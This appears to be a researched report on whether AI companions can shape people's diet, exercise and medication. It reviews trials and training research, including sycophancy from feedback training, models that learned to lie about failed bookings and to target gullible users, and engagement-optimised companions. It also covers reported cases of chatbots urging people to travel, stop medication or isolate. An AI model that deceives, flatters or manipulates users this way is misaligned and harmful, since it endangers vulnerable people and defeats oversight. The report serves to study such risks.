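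Sixty-six of the participants returned a week later for a second session. Both groups were active for about a minute less than before and were slightly less attached to Misty. The novelty had probably worn off, or people no longer felt they had to be polite.

### Weight-loss robots and virtual pets

Researchers were trying to use such bonds to improve health long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In 2008, Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal of MIT published a study of 45 people who were trying to lose weight. Some got a small robot that talked to them every day about what they had eaten and how much they had exercised. Others got a computer running similar software, or a paper log. The robot group kept records for nearly twice as long as the paper group, and longer than the computer group. People who keep such records tend to lose more weight, but the study lasted only about six weeks,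 too short to establish whether the robot's users did.

Researchers have used young people's urge to care for a virtual pet to encourage healthier habits. Sahara Byrne and colleagues at Cornell had young teenagers send photographs of their breakfast to a pet on their phone, which reacted to what they had eaten. Teenagers whose pet could look sad as well as happy ate breakfast more often than those whose pet could only look happy. At the University of Georgia, Kyle Johnsen, Sun Joo Ahn and colleagues gave children at a summer camp a virtual dog that learned tricks when its owner met exercise goals. Over three days, these children were active for about an hour more per day than children who had the same goals but no dog.

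An hour a day is a very large effect and is unlikely to have lasted the summer. The breakfast study is more relevant to today's companions because the pet's sadness seems to have influenced the teenagers. Eating breakfast was probably good for them, but a pet could just as easily be designed to look sad whenever they ate.

### Do people walk more for a coach they like?

A chatbot can do much more than a virtual pet to make people like it. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this gets people walking. The researchers gave 280 students in Lausanne a goal of 10,000 steps a day and randomly assigned each to exercise alone, with another student, or with an AI partner called Alex that appeared as either a human or a cyborg. Partners could chat and see each other's progress for three months. The app then counted steps for another three months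 without the partners. Because Alex can't walk, GPT-4o generated made-up step counts for it, which were meant to challenge the student without discouraging them. The students knew that Alex was an AI.

Students bonded more with Alex than with a human partner, rating the bond at 4 to 4.5 out of 7 compared with about 2.6. The human partners were easy to outdo because they were strangers and some pairs never exchanged a message. But the bond with Alex did not make students walk more. Step counts fell in every group during the three-month partner phase, which ran from late October to the end of January and included the exams. They fell about twice as far among students with Alex as among students exercising alone. "Despite all the kind words I didn't get more motivated," one student said. Others were irritated when Alex insisted on a walk they couldn't take or reminded them at a bad time. Alex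 wrote at 1 pm to anyone who had been silent for a day, whereas a just-in-time adaptive intervention would have tried to pick a better moment.

Direct comparisons showed no significant difference between students with Alex and students on their own. The trial could have missed a small benefit, because only 128 students supplied six months of step data and the researchers had chosen students who were already fairly active and had less room to improve. Still, it does not support the idea that a friendly AI partner gets people to walk more.

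*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot coach separately from the rest of a fitness app, also called Bloom. The app has weekly plans, reminders and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grows as the user exercises. For four weeks, 54 people used it either with Beebo, a cartoon bee that coached them and personalised their plans, or without any language model. Across both groups, people walked an average of 1,680 more steps a day than before the study. The share getting the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week doubled, from 36% to 72%.

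Beebo added nothing measurable to this. Daily steps rose by 692 fewer in the group with Beebo than in the group without it. The true difference could plausibly range from about 1,500 fewer steps to about 150 more, so a large benefit over the four weeks is unlikely. People with Beebo spent more than five times as long in the app and ended with more positive beliefs about exercise, which might help them keep it up. Their activity also seemed to decline less from week to week, but that difference was not statistically significant either. When Jörke and colleagues asked what had kept them going, people in both groups mostly mentioned the plans, the garden and the notifications.

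Bloom also may not have caused all of the 1,680-step gain. Everyone in the trial got some version of the app, and people who join an exercise study often want to become more active anyway.

A third trial varied only the coach's empathy. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of a WhatsApp coach. One was instructed not to be empathetic, one kept the model's usual manner, and one responded to signs of distress as health professionals do. Each participant switched to a different version every week for six weeks. Participants reported an average of 4,741 steps a day with the unempathetic coach, 5,217 with the usual one and 4,885 with the most empathetic, but these differences were not statistically significant. Their intention to follow the advice changed more favourably over time with the most empathetic coach than with the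 unempathetic one, but the gap was less than half a point on a five-point scale over the six weeks.

Participants struggled to tell the versions apart. Li and colleagues suggest that empathy can influence people who don't consciously notice it, which is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the versions were too similar to have much effect. The trial began with 33 people and the analysis includes only 13, so it could have detected only a very large difference in steps.

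Together, these trials suggest that making a coach friendlier does little to make people walk more. They don't show what would happen if the coach used that friendship to pressure people. Beebo asked people what they wanted to do and offered to reschedule what they had missed, and one user complained that "the AI kind of was talking me out of doing the work". Misty did appeal to people's feelings for it, and they stayed on their feet for longer. A trial lasting months in which a companion asks people to exercise for the companion's sake would be more relevant to Ruth's situation than any of these, but nobody has run one yet.

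### Changing what people eat

There is less evidence about food, partly because researchers usually have to ask people what they ate.

In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot on 24 people who thought they should eat better but had no plans to start within the next month. They instructed an open model, Llama 3, to use motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people talk themselves into a change by asking about their own reasons for it. Each person had a conversation of about ten minutes with this version and another with the ordinary model.

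People's intention to change their diet immediately rose after both conversations, but more after the counselling version. Their knowledge of healthy eating and their beliefs about its risks and benefits hardly changed. In the last third of the conversations with the counselling version, people made 19 statements committing to a change and none resisting one. With the ordinary model, they were still about as likely to resist as to say something neutral.

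One participant said the chatbot had asked how a "sugar addiction" fitted with the kind of person they wanted to be. They found the question uncomfortable, but it led them to take the problem more seriously. A good counsellor might ask the same question, but it could cause serious harm to someone with an eating disorder.

Bak and colleagues measured intentions immediately after each conversation and did not follow participants up, so the experiment can't show whether anyone ate differently. The nutrition researchers also watched the conversations live through screen sharing, which may have made participants reluctant to say that they didn't plan to cut down on sugar. Even people who sincerely intend to eat better often don't. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a chatbot can get people to say they will change their diet than that it can get them to change it.

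### How long the effects last

Most of these studies are too short to show whether a habit lasts, and there are signs that the influence fades. Misty's visitors moved less in the second session. People with Beebo spent about seven minutes in the app on the first day and two and a half on the last. Kidd and Breazeal's robot kept people interested better than paper did, but only over weeks.

*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tracked the decline day by day, using personalised videos instead of a companion. AI put each participant's face on the body of a fitter person doing crunches and wall-sits (sitting against a wall without a chair). Participants watched the videos before doing the same exercises, while a control group exercised without watching the videos.

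People who watched the videos improved faster than the control group for about two weeks. After that, the two groups improved at about the same rate, but the video group kept its lead. In the final week, its gain since the first day was 28 percentage points larger for crunches and 31 points larger for wall-sits. Someone who began with 20 crunches would be doing five or six more than without the videos. Only 15 of the 31 participants stayed to the end, so the size of this lead is uncertain.

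The result shows that people can keep what they gained from a prompt after its novelty wears off. He and colleagues think participants had adopted the fitter version of themselves as their standard. The participants may also simply have got stronger from training harder in the first fortnight. However, the study paid people for each full week of daily exercises, so it shows how hard they tried during the exercises but not whether they would have done any without the money.

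Alex and Beebo could say something new every day, but their users still complained of repetitive messages. That ability may not be enough for a companion to hold people's attention for longer than a repeated video does.

### Robots and dolls for older people

Reminders may be most useful to older people who live alone. ElliQ, a tabletop robot that New York State gives to older residents, can remind its owner to take medicine and suggest exercise. In South Korea, local authorities have given thousands of older people a doll called Hyodol that looks and sounds like a young child. It reminds its owner to eat and take medicine, and can alert a carer if it detects no movement for a long time. Many owners treat it like a grandchild, so it may make them want to please a child, as Misty did, but every day and at home.

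Most of the figures that companies and agencies give for these devices concern use and mood. For example, ElliQ's users average 41 interactions a day with it, which shows that they talk to it but doesn't show whether they take their medicine. New York's Office for the Aging has also reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among ElliQ's users. That figure comes from the users' own reports, without a comparison group, and doesn't measure whether they eat regular meals.

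Studies of the Hyodol doll have reported that people's mood improved and they took their medicine more reliably, but most compared the same people before and after they received the doll. People often get such a device when they are doing especially badly, and some would have improved anyway. The doll may also come with visits from a care worker, who can check the pillbox. A fair test would give similar visits to a second group with no doll or with an ordinary talking alarm.

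Independent research on American devices is at an early stage. The Texas study of ElliQ and the UC Davis trial of a medication device have not yet reported results. For now, the main reason to believe that a companion robot helps people take their medicine is that reminders help them do so.

There is fairly good evidence that plain reminders help people take their medicine. In 2016, Jay Thakkar and colleagues pooled 16 randomised trials of text messages for people with chronic diseases and found that the messages roughly doubled the odds of taking medicine as prescribed. If half of patients would otherwise have done so, about two thirds would with the messages. Many of the trials relied on patients' own reports and lasted only a few months. People don't become attached to text messages, so attachment is not necessary for getting them to take their medicine.

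### Whether the bond or the reminder does the work

The same seems to be true of exercise. Li and colleagues cite a review of 19 trials in which older coaching chatbots added an average of 735 steps a day, or seven or eight minutes of walking. Those chatbots mostly followed fixed scripts, and few people would have thought of them as friends. In the Bloom trial, people with plans and reminders but no chatbot became at least as active as people who also had Beebo. Most of the benefit in these studies appears to come from having a goal, tracking it and getting a reminder.

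A bond could still help by keeping people using the reminders. The best example is Kidd and Breazeal's robot, which people kept using after others had given up on paper logs. Someone who has stopped noticing her phone alarm may still answer a doll that calls her Grandma. This effect could matter a great deal over several years, but it wouldn't show up in a four-week trial that pays participants to stay until the end.

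Such devices can be useful even if the bond isn't powerful. An extra seven minutes of walking a day is worth having for someone who hardly walks, and an app can offer it to millions of people who will never have a personal trainer. Some benefits also don't show up in an average. One woman who used Bloom had foot problems that ruled out ordinary exercise programmes, but she could tell Beebo what she could do and get a plan to match. Another participant, who was recovering from a car accident, compared Beebo's encouragement to what she got from her physical therapist. When a device reminds someone with dementia to eat lunch, their husband or wife can also spend an afternoon out of the house, as Brenda Marquis found.

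These benefits came with safeguards that a commercial companion may lack. Silacci and colleagues read every conversation with Alex each week to check for unsafe advice, and Jörke and colleagues had experts try to provoke Beebo into giving bad advice before anyone used it. Chatbots have given people harmful health advice outside such trials. The modest results are averages across participants who were mostly willing volunteers, and few had used their coach for more than a few months. The results give little reason to think an ordinary friendly coach could take over someone's diet or daily routine, but they don't rule out a much stronger effect on a lonely person who has talked to the same companion for years.

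## How could a companion learn to manipulate without being told to?

A chatbot can say things its makers never asked for, which is why Silacci and colleagues read Alex's conversations every week. A language model first learns to predict text from books, websites and forums. Developers then train it on example conversations and reward it for replies that raters, users or another model score highly. The company chooses which version to release, and on some platforms users write the character it plays. A companion could learn to use guilt trips or jealousy at any of these stages, even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

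### Jealousy copied from text

Knox and colleagues suggest that possessive companions may be imitating the jealous lovers in fiction and forum posts. In one of their examples, from February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine told the journalist Kevin Roose that he and his spouse didn't love each other and that he was in love with the chatbot. Microsoft had little to gain from a chatbot that insulted a user's marriage, so imitation is a more plausible explanation than a drive for engagement. But Knox and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis, and we can't tell from one conversation which texts the chatbot's words came from.

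There is better evidence that models copy sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. One test measured how readily a model responded to requests for personal advice by comforting people, accepting their side of the story and not telling them what to do. Scores were 41–53% when the models had only learned to predict text and 75–84% after training on example conversations. The next stage, which used comparisons between better and worse replies, increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases. The earliest versions needed a different prompt, which may account for part of the jump. Still, models seem able to become sycophantic by copying examples before anyone rewards them for it. The same could be true of guilt trips, but the study didn't test for them.

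### Characters written by users

Character.ai has a character called "possessive boyfriend". The model needs no special training to act jealous, because it is given a description of the character before the conversation and plays the part. This route has the most direct evidence, since the cause is in the character's name. People who choose this character presumably expect possessiveness and may enjoy it as fiction. It could do more harm if it had access to the user's location, for example through a smartwatch.

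When users write the characters, selection can also happen without training. If a platform displays its most-used characters first, the ones that are hardest to leave will tend to appear near the top, whatever their authors intended.

Information about a user can also change a model's behaviour. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages from invented users, many of which called for correction or caution. When the researchers put a profile of the user directly before the message, the models agreed inappropriately 7 percentage points more often. Earlier personal conversation also increased inappropriate agreement, even when it came from a different user. Companions usually store information about their users, so they may be particularly prone to this.

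### Training on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

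Users' approval also helped to get the update released. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave the users' reactions more weight. It finished the rollout on a Friday, had seen the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

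This is good evidence that a major company can make a chatbot more manipulative by accident, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up button was the cause, because the update also changed the model's memory and used newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

How much people like flattery also depends on who they are and what they are judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between pairs of replies. The winning reply was more agreeable than the loser in 28% of votes, less agreeable in 20%, and equally agreeable in the rest. The gap grew to 23 percentage points when the user had said something wrong about morals or relationships. In another dataset, raters whom researchers had recruited in five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable reply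 in such cases. A company that trains on its own users' votes may therefore get more flattery than one that recruits a varied panel.

A companion trained on users' approval is more likely to learn to flatter them than to make them feel guilty. The clingy farewells in De Freitas's experiments made people angry, and angry people seldom give a good rating. If Ruth's companion learned from her ratings, it would be more likely to say that she deserved a rest than to say that it was sad without her.

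### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training a model on user approval can teach it worse behavior than flattery. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on ratings from users simulated by language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to write more replies like the ones these users had liked and fewer like the ones they had disliked.

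In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool didn't work. They gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist about wanting to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave high ratings if it supported them. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage them.

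The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while everyone else seemed independent. The model learned to encourage the 2% and continued to give the others sensible advice. It could do this even when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility. In a version where 10% of users were vulnerable, the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, which almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

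The model that targeted 2% of users passed standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity because it behaved well with almost everyone. Attempts to fix the problem sometimes backfired. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to discourage people from travelling.

The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what a model may do if such users exist, not how common they are. The conversations were also just one or two exchanges long. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase much. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a model could learn a slow strategy, such as making someone dependent over several months before asking for anything.

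Later evidence supports parts of the experiment, which is now two years old. The GPT-4o update showed the effect of user approval on a real product, which flattered people in general but is not known to have targeted particular users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. On simulated social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 189% more disinformation and 16% more promotion of harmful behaviour, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

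Simulated users are also becoming more realistic. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that uses the logs of 2.5 million users of a Chinese platform to predict how people will react to online content. Developers could use a similar model of companion users to find out which messages keep users talking. No published experiment appears to have trained a companion on real people's feedback and checked whether it learned to target vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues thought such a study would be very costly and might be unethical.

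### Keeping the version that holds people longest

A company can also end up with a manipulative companion by choosing between versions. Suppose it tests two, and one happens to protest when users say goodbye. If the company compares only the minutes people spend in the app, it may release that version without anyone having read how it responds to goodbyes.

Microsoft's XiaoIce, a companion launched in China in 2014, had an explicit engagement objective. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) define its reward as the expected number of turns per conversation. They averaged this over one to six months, because bland questions can prolong one conversation but discourage people from returning. XiaoIce reached an average of 23 turns. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports that its longest conversation in China lasted 29 hours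 and 33 minutes, and treats such long sessions as evidence of the chatbot's value to users.

Zhou and colleagues worried about addiction. They write that XiaoIce might make someone take a break after talking for too long, or suggest going to bed if a user starts a long chat at 2 am. But one of their sample conversations begins with a tired woman saying good night and XiaoIce replying, "But I am not sleepy yet." The conversation lasts more than 30 turns, and the paper presents it as an example of empathy. XiaoIce does also suggest going to sleep, and the woman seems to want company after a break-up.

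Longer conversations can also bring in money. The Japanese version of XiaoIce could offer grocery coupons when someone mentioned needing something, and Zhou and colleagues report that people took up these offers much more often than they responded to ordinary advertising. A company that earns money this way has a reason to want longer conversations and users who trust the companion.

In 2023, Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research described training a model to predict which replies would keep people chatting, then having their companion app, Chai, favour those replies. In tests on real users, conversations became up to 70% longer and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%. Yet among the five apps that used manipulative farewells in De Freitas's audit, Chai used them least often. The app may have changed between the two studies. Still, training for engagement doesn't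 necessarily produce the clingiest companion, because a companion can also keep people talking by being more fun.

### A missed walk

Companies could reward a companion for improving people's health instead of for keeping them online. Suppose Ruth misses her afternoon walk, and her companion can either send a neutral reminder or say that it was sad to see her give up. Knox and colleagues cite a report that some real companions say they are hurt when users stop using them or delete their accounts. The numbers below are invented.

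| Message | A walk follows | Chat afterwards | User is distressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reminder | 30% of the time | 4 minutes | 10% of the time |
| Guilt message | 40% of the time | 9 minutes | 60% of the time |

If the companion is rewarded for minutes of chat, it will learn to send Ruth the guilt message, because that message keeps her chatting for nine minutes instead of four. It will learn the same thing if it is rewarded for her walks, since the guilt message gets her to walk 40% of the time instead of 30%. Switching to a health goal makes no difference to Ruth, because neither reward takes her distress into account.

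The designers could subtract a penalty, w, from the companion's score whenever a message distresses someone. The neutral reminder then scores 0.30 − 0.1w on average and the guilt message scores 0.40 − 0.6w, so the neutral reminder scores higher only if w is greater than 0.2. For every 100 missed walks, the guilt message produces ten more walks than the neutral reminder but distresses 50 more people. To favor the neutral reminder, the designers therefore have to count distressing one person as worse than losing a fifth of a walk.

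They also have to detect the distress. If people hide it half the time, the recorded rates are 5% and 30%, and the penalty has to be above 0.4 to have the same effect. A penalty that seemed large enough could fail because Ruth is too polite to complain.

Nobody knows whether real guilt messages would produce more walks. Pressure often makes people resist, and if it did here, a companion rewarded for walks would learn to send the neutral reminder. But a companion that personalises its messages could still learn to use guilt on a few people. Suppose two in every 100 users depend on the companion, and 60% of them walk after the guilt message, compared with 25% of other users. Suppose also that 30% of users in both groups walk after the neutral reminder. If the companion has to send everyone the same message, the neutral reminder works better, by 30% to about 26%. If it can choose a message for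 each user, it will send the guilt message to the dependent users, which is the pattern Williams and colleagues found.

### If the companion changes what someone wants

In this example, Ruth always wants to walk more. But a companion that talks to her for years could also change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later, she asks it to ignore that and order fast food. If the assistant is rewarded for her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health makes her happier than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then end up eating badly and be sincerely pleased with the assistant, though this outcome would have horrified her when she started.

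Standard training assumes that a person scores the same outcome the same way throughout. Carroll and colleagues instead let the score depend on the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change her state of mind, so someone has to decide which state of mind the score should depend on.

In their simplest example, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy content, so the first showing scores −100. It also changes his mind, so each later showing scores +100. After three showings, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that maximizes the sum of his reactions, scored as they occur, will convert him. A system that plans further ahead therefore has more to gain from slow influence. But planning ahead can also reveal harms that a short-sighted system would miss, such as users losing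 trust in a website full of clickbait. For this reason, XiaoIce's averages over several months might have discouraged short-term tricks, while making a strong bond with the user more valuable.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts and find a problem with each.

| Who scores the outcome | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person as she is at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please later |
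| The person as she is at the end | The AI can influence her in any way that leaves her satisfied |
| The person as she was at the start | She cannot change her mind, even for good reasons |
| The person she would have become without the AI | The AI has no reason to help her become wiser than that |
| The person at each moment, but the AI must leave her wants to develop as they would have without it | The AI may have to do almost nothing |
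| The person right now, with no planning ahead | The AI is less useful and can still manipulate her, as clickbait does |
| The version of her that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which version that is |
| Every version of her, all of whom must be at least as well off as without the AI | If they disagree, the AI may have to do nothing |

User ratings come closest to the second row, because people rate the companion after it has had a chance to influence them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a slow version of this problem called "preference laundering", in which a system moves people towards wants that are profitable for its owner and then appears to be serving those wants.

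For a companion that helps with diet or exercise, it seems reasonable to start with Ruth's earlier judgement, since she set her goal before the companion had influenced her. But she must be able to overrule it, and the goal should change if her knee starts to hurt or her doctor tells her to rest. A change of mind deserves more suspicion if the companion caused it, especially if the new preference also makes money for the company. This doesn't give designers a formula, but Carroll and colleagues point out that people often manage to help one another in acceptable ways without one.

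### Would a company want this?

No public evidence shows that a company has trained a companion to make people feel guilty, but companies do sometimes seem to use guilt on purpose in text that their staff presumably wrote. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) includes a complaint about a message that mentioned "the love that we shared" to someone deleting their account. The complaint suggests that at least one company was willing to use people's attachment to keep them as customers, but it doesn't show that the company trained its chatbot to do the same.

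Manipulation is also avoidable, since the farewell audit found none by Flourish. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from that result that manipulation is a design choice, though the other companies may never have checked what their characters said. Chatbots also don't seem to be getting steadily worse, as *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time among the models it compared.

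Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid making users feel guilty, since guilt may drive them away. In De Freitas's experiments, people who read a needy farewell were much more inclined to stop using the app, though the promise of "one more thing" had no such effect. A company that tests a new version for a week may count the extra minutes of use but miss later cancellations, which a six-month test should reveal. But the fear of losing customers gives the least protection to people who depend on their companion, because they are the least likely to leave.

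## Has an AI system already steered someone's eating, movements or medicine to their harm?

The users who find it hardest to leave a companion are also the ones it could harm most. A few of them, or their families, have told courts and journalists what a chatbot led them to do. There is fairly strong evidence that a chatbot has directed someone into danger through their movements or medicine, and weaker evidence for food. Much of this evidence comes from people who are suing or grieving, and the companies often hold conversations that nobody else has seen.

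### Food

In December 2024, two Texas families sued Google and the company behind Character.AI. One of the children was J.F., an autistic boy who had downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 15, without telling his parents. In their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), the families say that he soon began eating less, lost 20 pounds in a few months, almost stopped talking, and panicked when he tried to leave the house. His mother didn't discover the app until November. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother whose story closely matches J.F.'s said that her son had "stopped eating and bathing", a stronger claim than the lawsuit's.

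In the messages in the Texas complaint, one character told J.F. it could never express how much it adored him, and others called his parents useless and neglectful. When he planned to show his parents that he had hurt himself, a character told him they didn't sound like people who would care, though another asked him to promise not to hurt himself again. These messages are good evidence that some characters encouraged him to pull away from his family. But the complaint's description of his weight loss mentions no message about food and connects the weight loss to the app only by timing. Anxious and depressed teenagers often lose their appetite, so the app may have made him lose weight by making him miserable, or he may have turned to it because he was already unhappy.

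It is also hard to judge how attached he was. He talked to many characters, and although he became violent when his mother took his phone away, he may have been upset about losing the phone itself.

A court may never decide what caused the weight loss. Google and Character.AI agreed in January to settle several families' lawsuits, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Dawn lists suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and reports that the terms were secret and the settlements still needed court approval. Character.AI and the families' lawyers later issued a joint statement about keeping young people safe, according to ABC17 News. Google had earlier denied any role in designing or managing Character.AI's models, Bloomberg Government reports in *Autistic Teen's Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder*.

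A journalist's test provides more direct evidence about food. In November 2024, Futurism reported that Character.AI hosted characters that acted as weight-loss coaches and encouraged a reporter posing as a 16-year-old to aim for an unhealthily low weight. The company removed the characters the reporter pointed out. The Texas families make a similar allegation about other teenagers. The test shows what the characters would write, but not how they affected real users. Someone who picks such a character may already have an eating disorder, and the character could make it worse, especially if they have come to care about its approval.

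### Movement

The clearest case of a chatbot sending someone into danger is Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey. A stroke had impaired his thinking years earlier, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that Wongbandue had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a flirtatious persona created by Meta, on Facebook Messenger. It repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. One evening in March 2025, he set off to catch a train, although his family tried to stop him. He fell on the way and died of his injuries three days later.

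His family gave Reuters the conversation, and Meta declined to comment on his death, so there is little doubt that the chatbot invited him and that he acted on it. Without the invitation he would not have been hurrying to a station in the dark, though he could have fallen on any evening walk.

The conversation was only about a thousand words, so this looks more like a sudden infatuation than a bond built over years. He also seems to have believed Billie was human, although the messages were labeled in the chat as AI-generated. That makes his case closer to a romance scam than to Ruth's situation, since she knows her companion is software.

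Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, apparently knew that he was talking to an AI. His father sued Google in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. The father alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew his son into delusions that ended in suicide in October 2025. CBS News reports that the complaint describes Gemini as his "AI wife". ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* describes the claim that Gemini convinced him it was conscious, that they were in love and that he had to free it from captivity.

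O'Brien (2026), writing for the Associated Press, reports the father's claim that Gemini guided his son, Gavalas, on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport. The mission failed. According to Law Commentary's *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot's Alleged Role in Man's Suicide*, the family's lawyers say that Gemini then directed him back to the same storage facility on 1 October, the day before he died. They also say that his messages about violence and suicide never led to a human review. Gemini also allegedly told him that his father was a foreign intelligence asset, which would have made it harder for him to ask his father for help.

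Google, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, replied that Gemini made clear it was AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. Both accounts could be true, because Gavalas and Gemini had been talking for two months and a chatbot can contradict itself. If Gavalas believed he was in love with a conscious AI, reminding him that it was an AI would not have challenged that belief.

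These are still allegations. If they are true, attachment played a larger part here than in the other cases, because Gavalas thought he was rescuing a partner. This would be an extreme form of the caregiving response. But his delusions may have been strong enough to make him act even if he hadn't loved the chatbot.

### Medicine and isolation

In June 2025, Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported that ChatGPT had told Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, to give up the sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication he said he was taking, take more ketamine, and have "minimal interaction" with other people. By his own account, he followed this advice and cut himself off from friends and family. Torres had started out using the chatbot for spreadsheets and legal questions. The advice came after he asked it, while fragile from a break-up, whether reality might be a computer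 simulation, and it told him he was one of the few people who could wake others from a false world.

Torres gave Hill a transcript of more than 2,000 pages, so what ChatGPT told him is better documented than what he did in response. When he later accused it of lying, it agreed and claimed to have done the same to 12 other people. That answer is not good evidence that it had a plan, because a chatbot that had gone along with his ideas about the simulation would probably go along with his accusation too. OpenAI told the newspaper it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce harmful behaviour.

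Torres talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day, but Hill describes a man who treated it more as an authority than as a friend. Attachment seems clearer in a second-hand account that Futurism reported the same month. A woman said that her sister, who had managed her schizophrenia with medication for years, stopped taking it after ChatGPT told her she did not have the illness. The sister was calling the chatbot her best friend. People with schizophrenia sometimes stop treatment without encouragement, so ChatGPT may have supported a decision the sister was already close to making.

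### A poisoning without attachment

A chatbot can also damage the health of someone who isn't attached to it. In August 2025, Audrey Eichenberger and two colleagues published the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride, a component of table salt, from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate and stayed for three weeks. His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

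Someone can therefore follow harmful dietary advice for months just because it sounds plausible. This fits the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which people gave money after ten minutes with an AI they had never used before.

Attachment matters more when information alone would not persuade someone to act. A person can follow ChatGPT's wrong advice about salt without being attached to it, but Wongbandue set off for New York because he thought a woman wanted to see him. Attachment may also make people less willing to listen to anyone else. Doctors could correct the ChatGPT user's diet once they understood what he was eating, whereas Wongbandue's family knew about his trip, objected and could not stop him.

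### How common such influence is

Nobody can tell from these cases how often chatbots influence people harmfully, because lawsuits and news stories concentrate on the worst outcomes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

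The researchers consider a person "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own or their actions conflict with their values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly measured a conversation's potential to disempower the user. For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. One version of Claude rated this potential from "none" to "severe" and looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user regretting what they had done.

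| What the conversation showed | Share of conversations | Number per day, if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| A severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis | About 0.3% | 300,000 |

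Sharma and colleagues think 100 million conversations a day is a conservative assumption, since more than 800 million people use ChatGPT each week. Even a rate below one in a thousand could therefore affect many people.

However, the rates are per conversation, and a few people may account for many of the cases. If severe reality distortion occurred at random across conversations, someone who talked to Claude five times a day would have about a 75% chance of at least one case within a year. More likely, most users never have one and a small group has them repeatedly. The 76,000 conversations a day would then involve fewer people, each in more danger.

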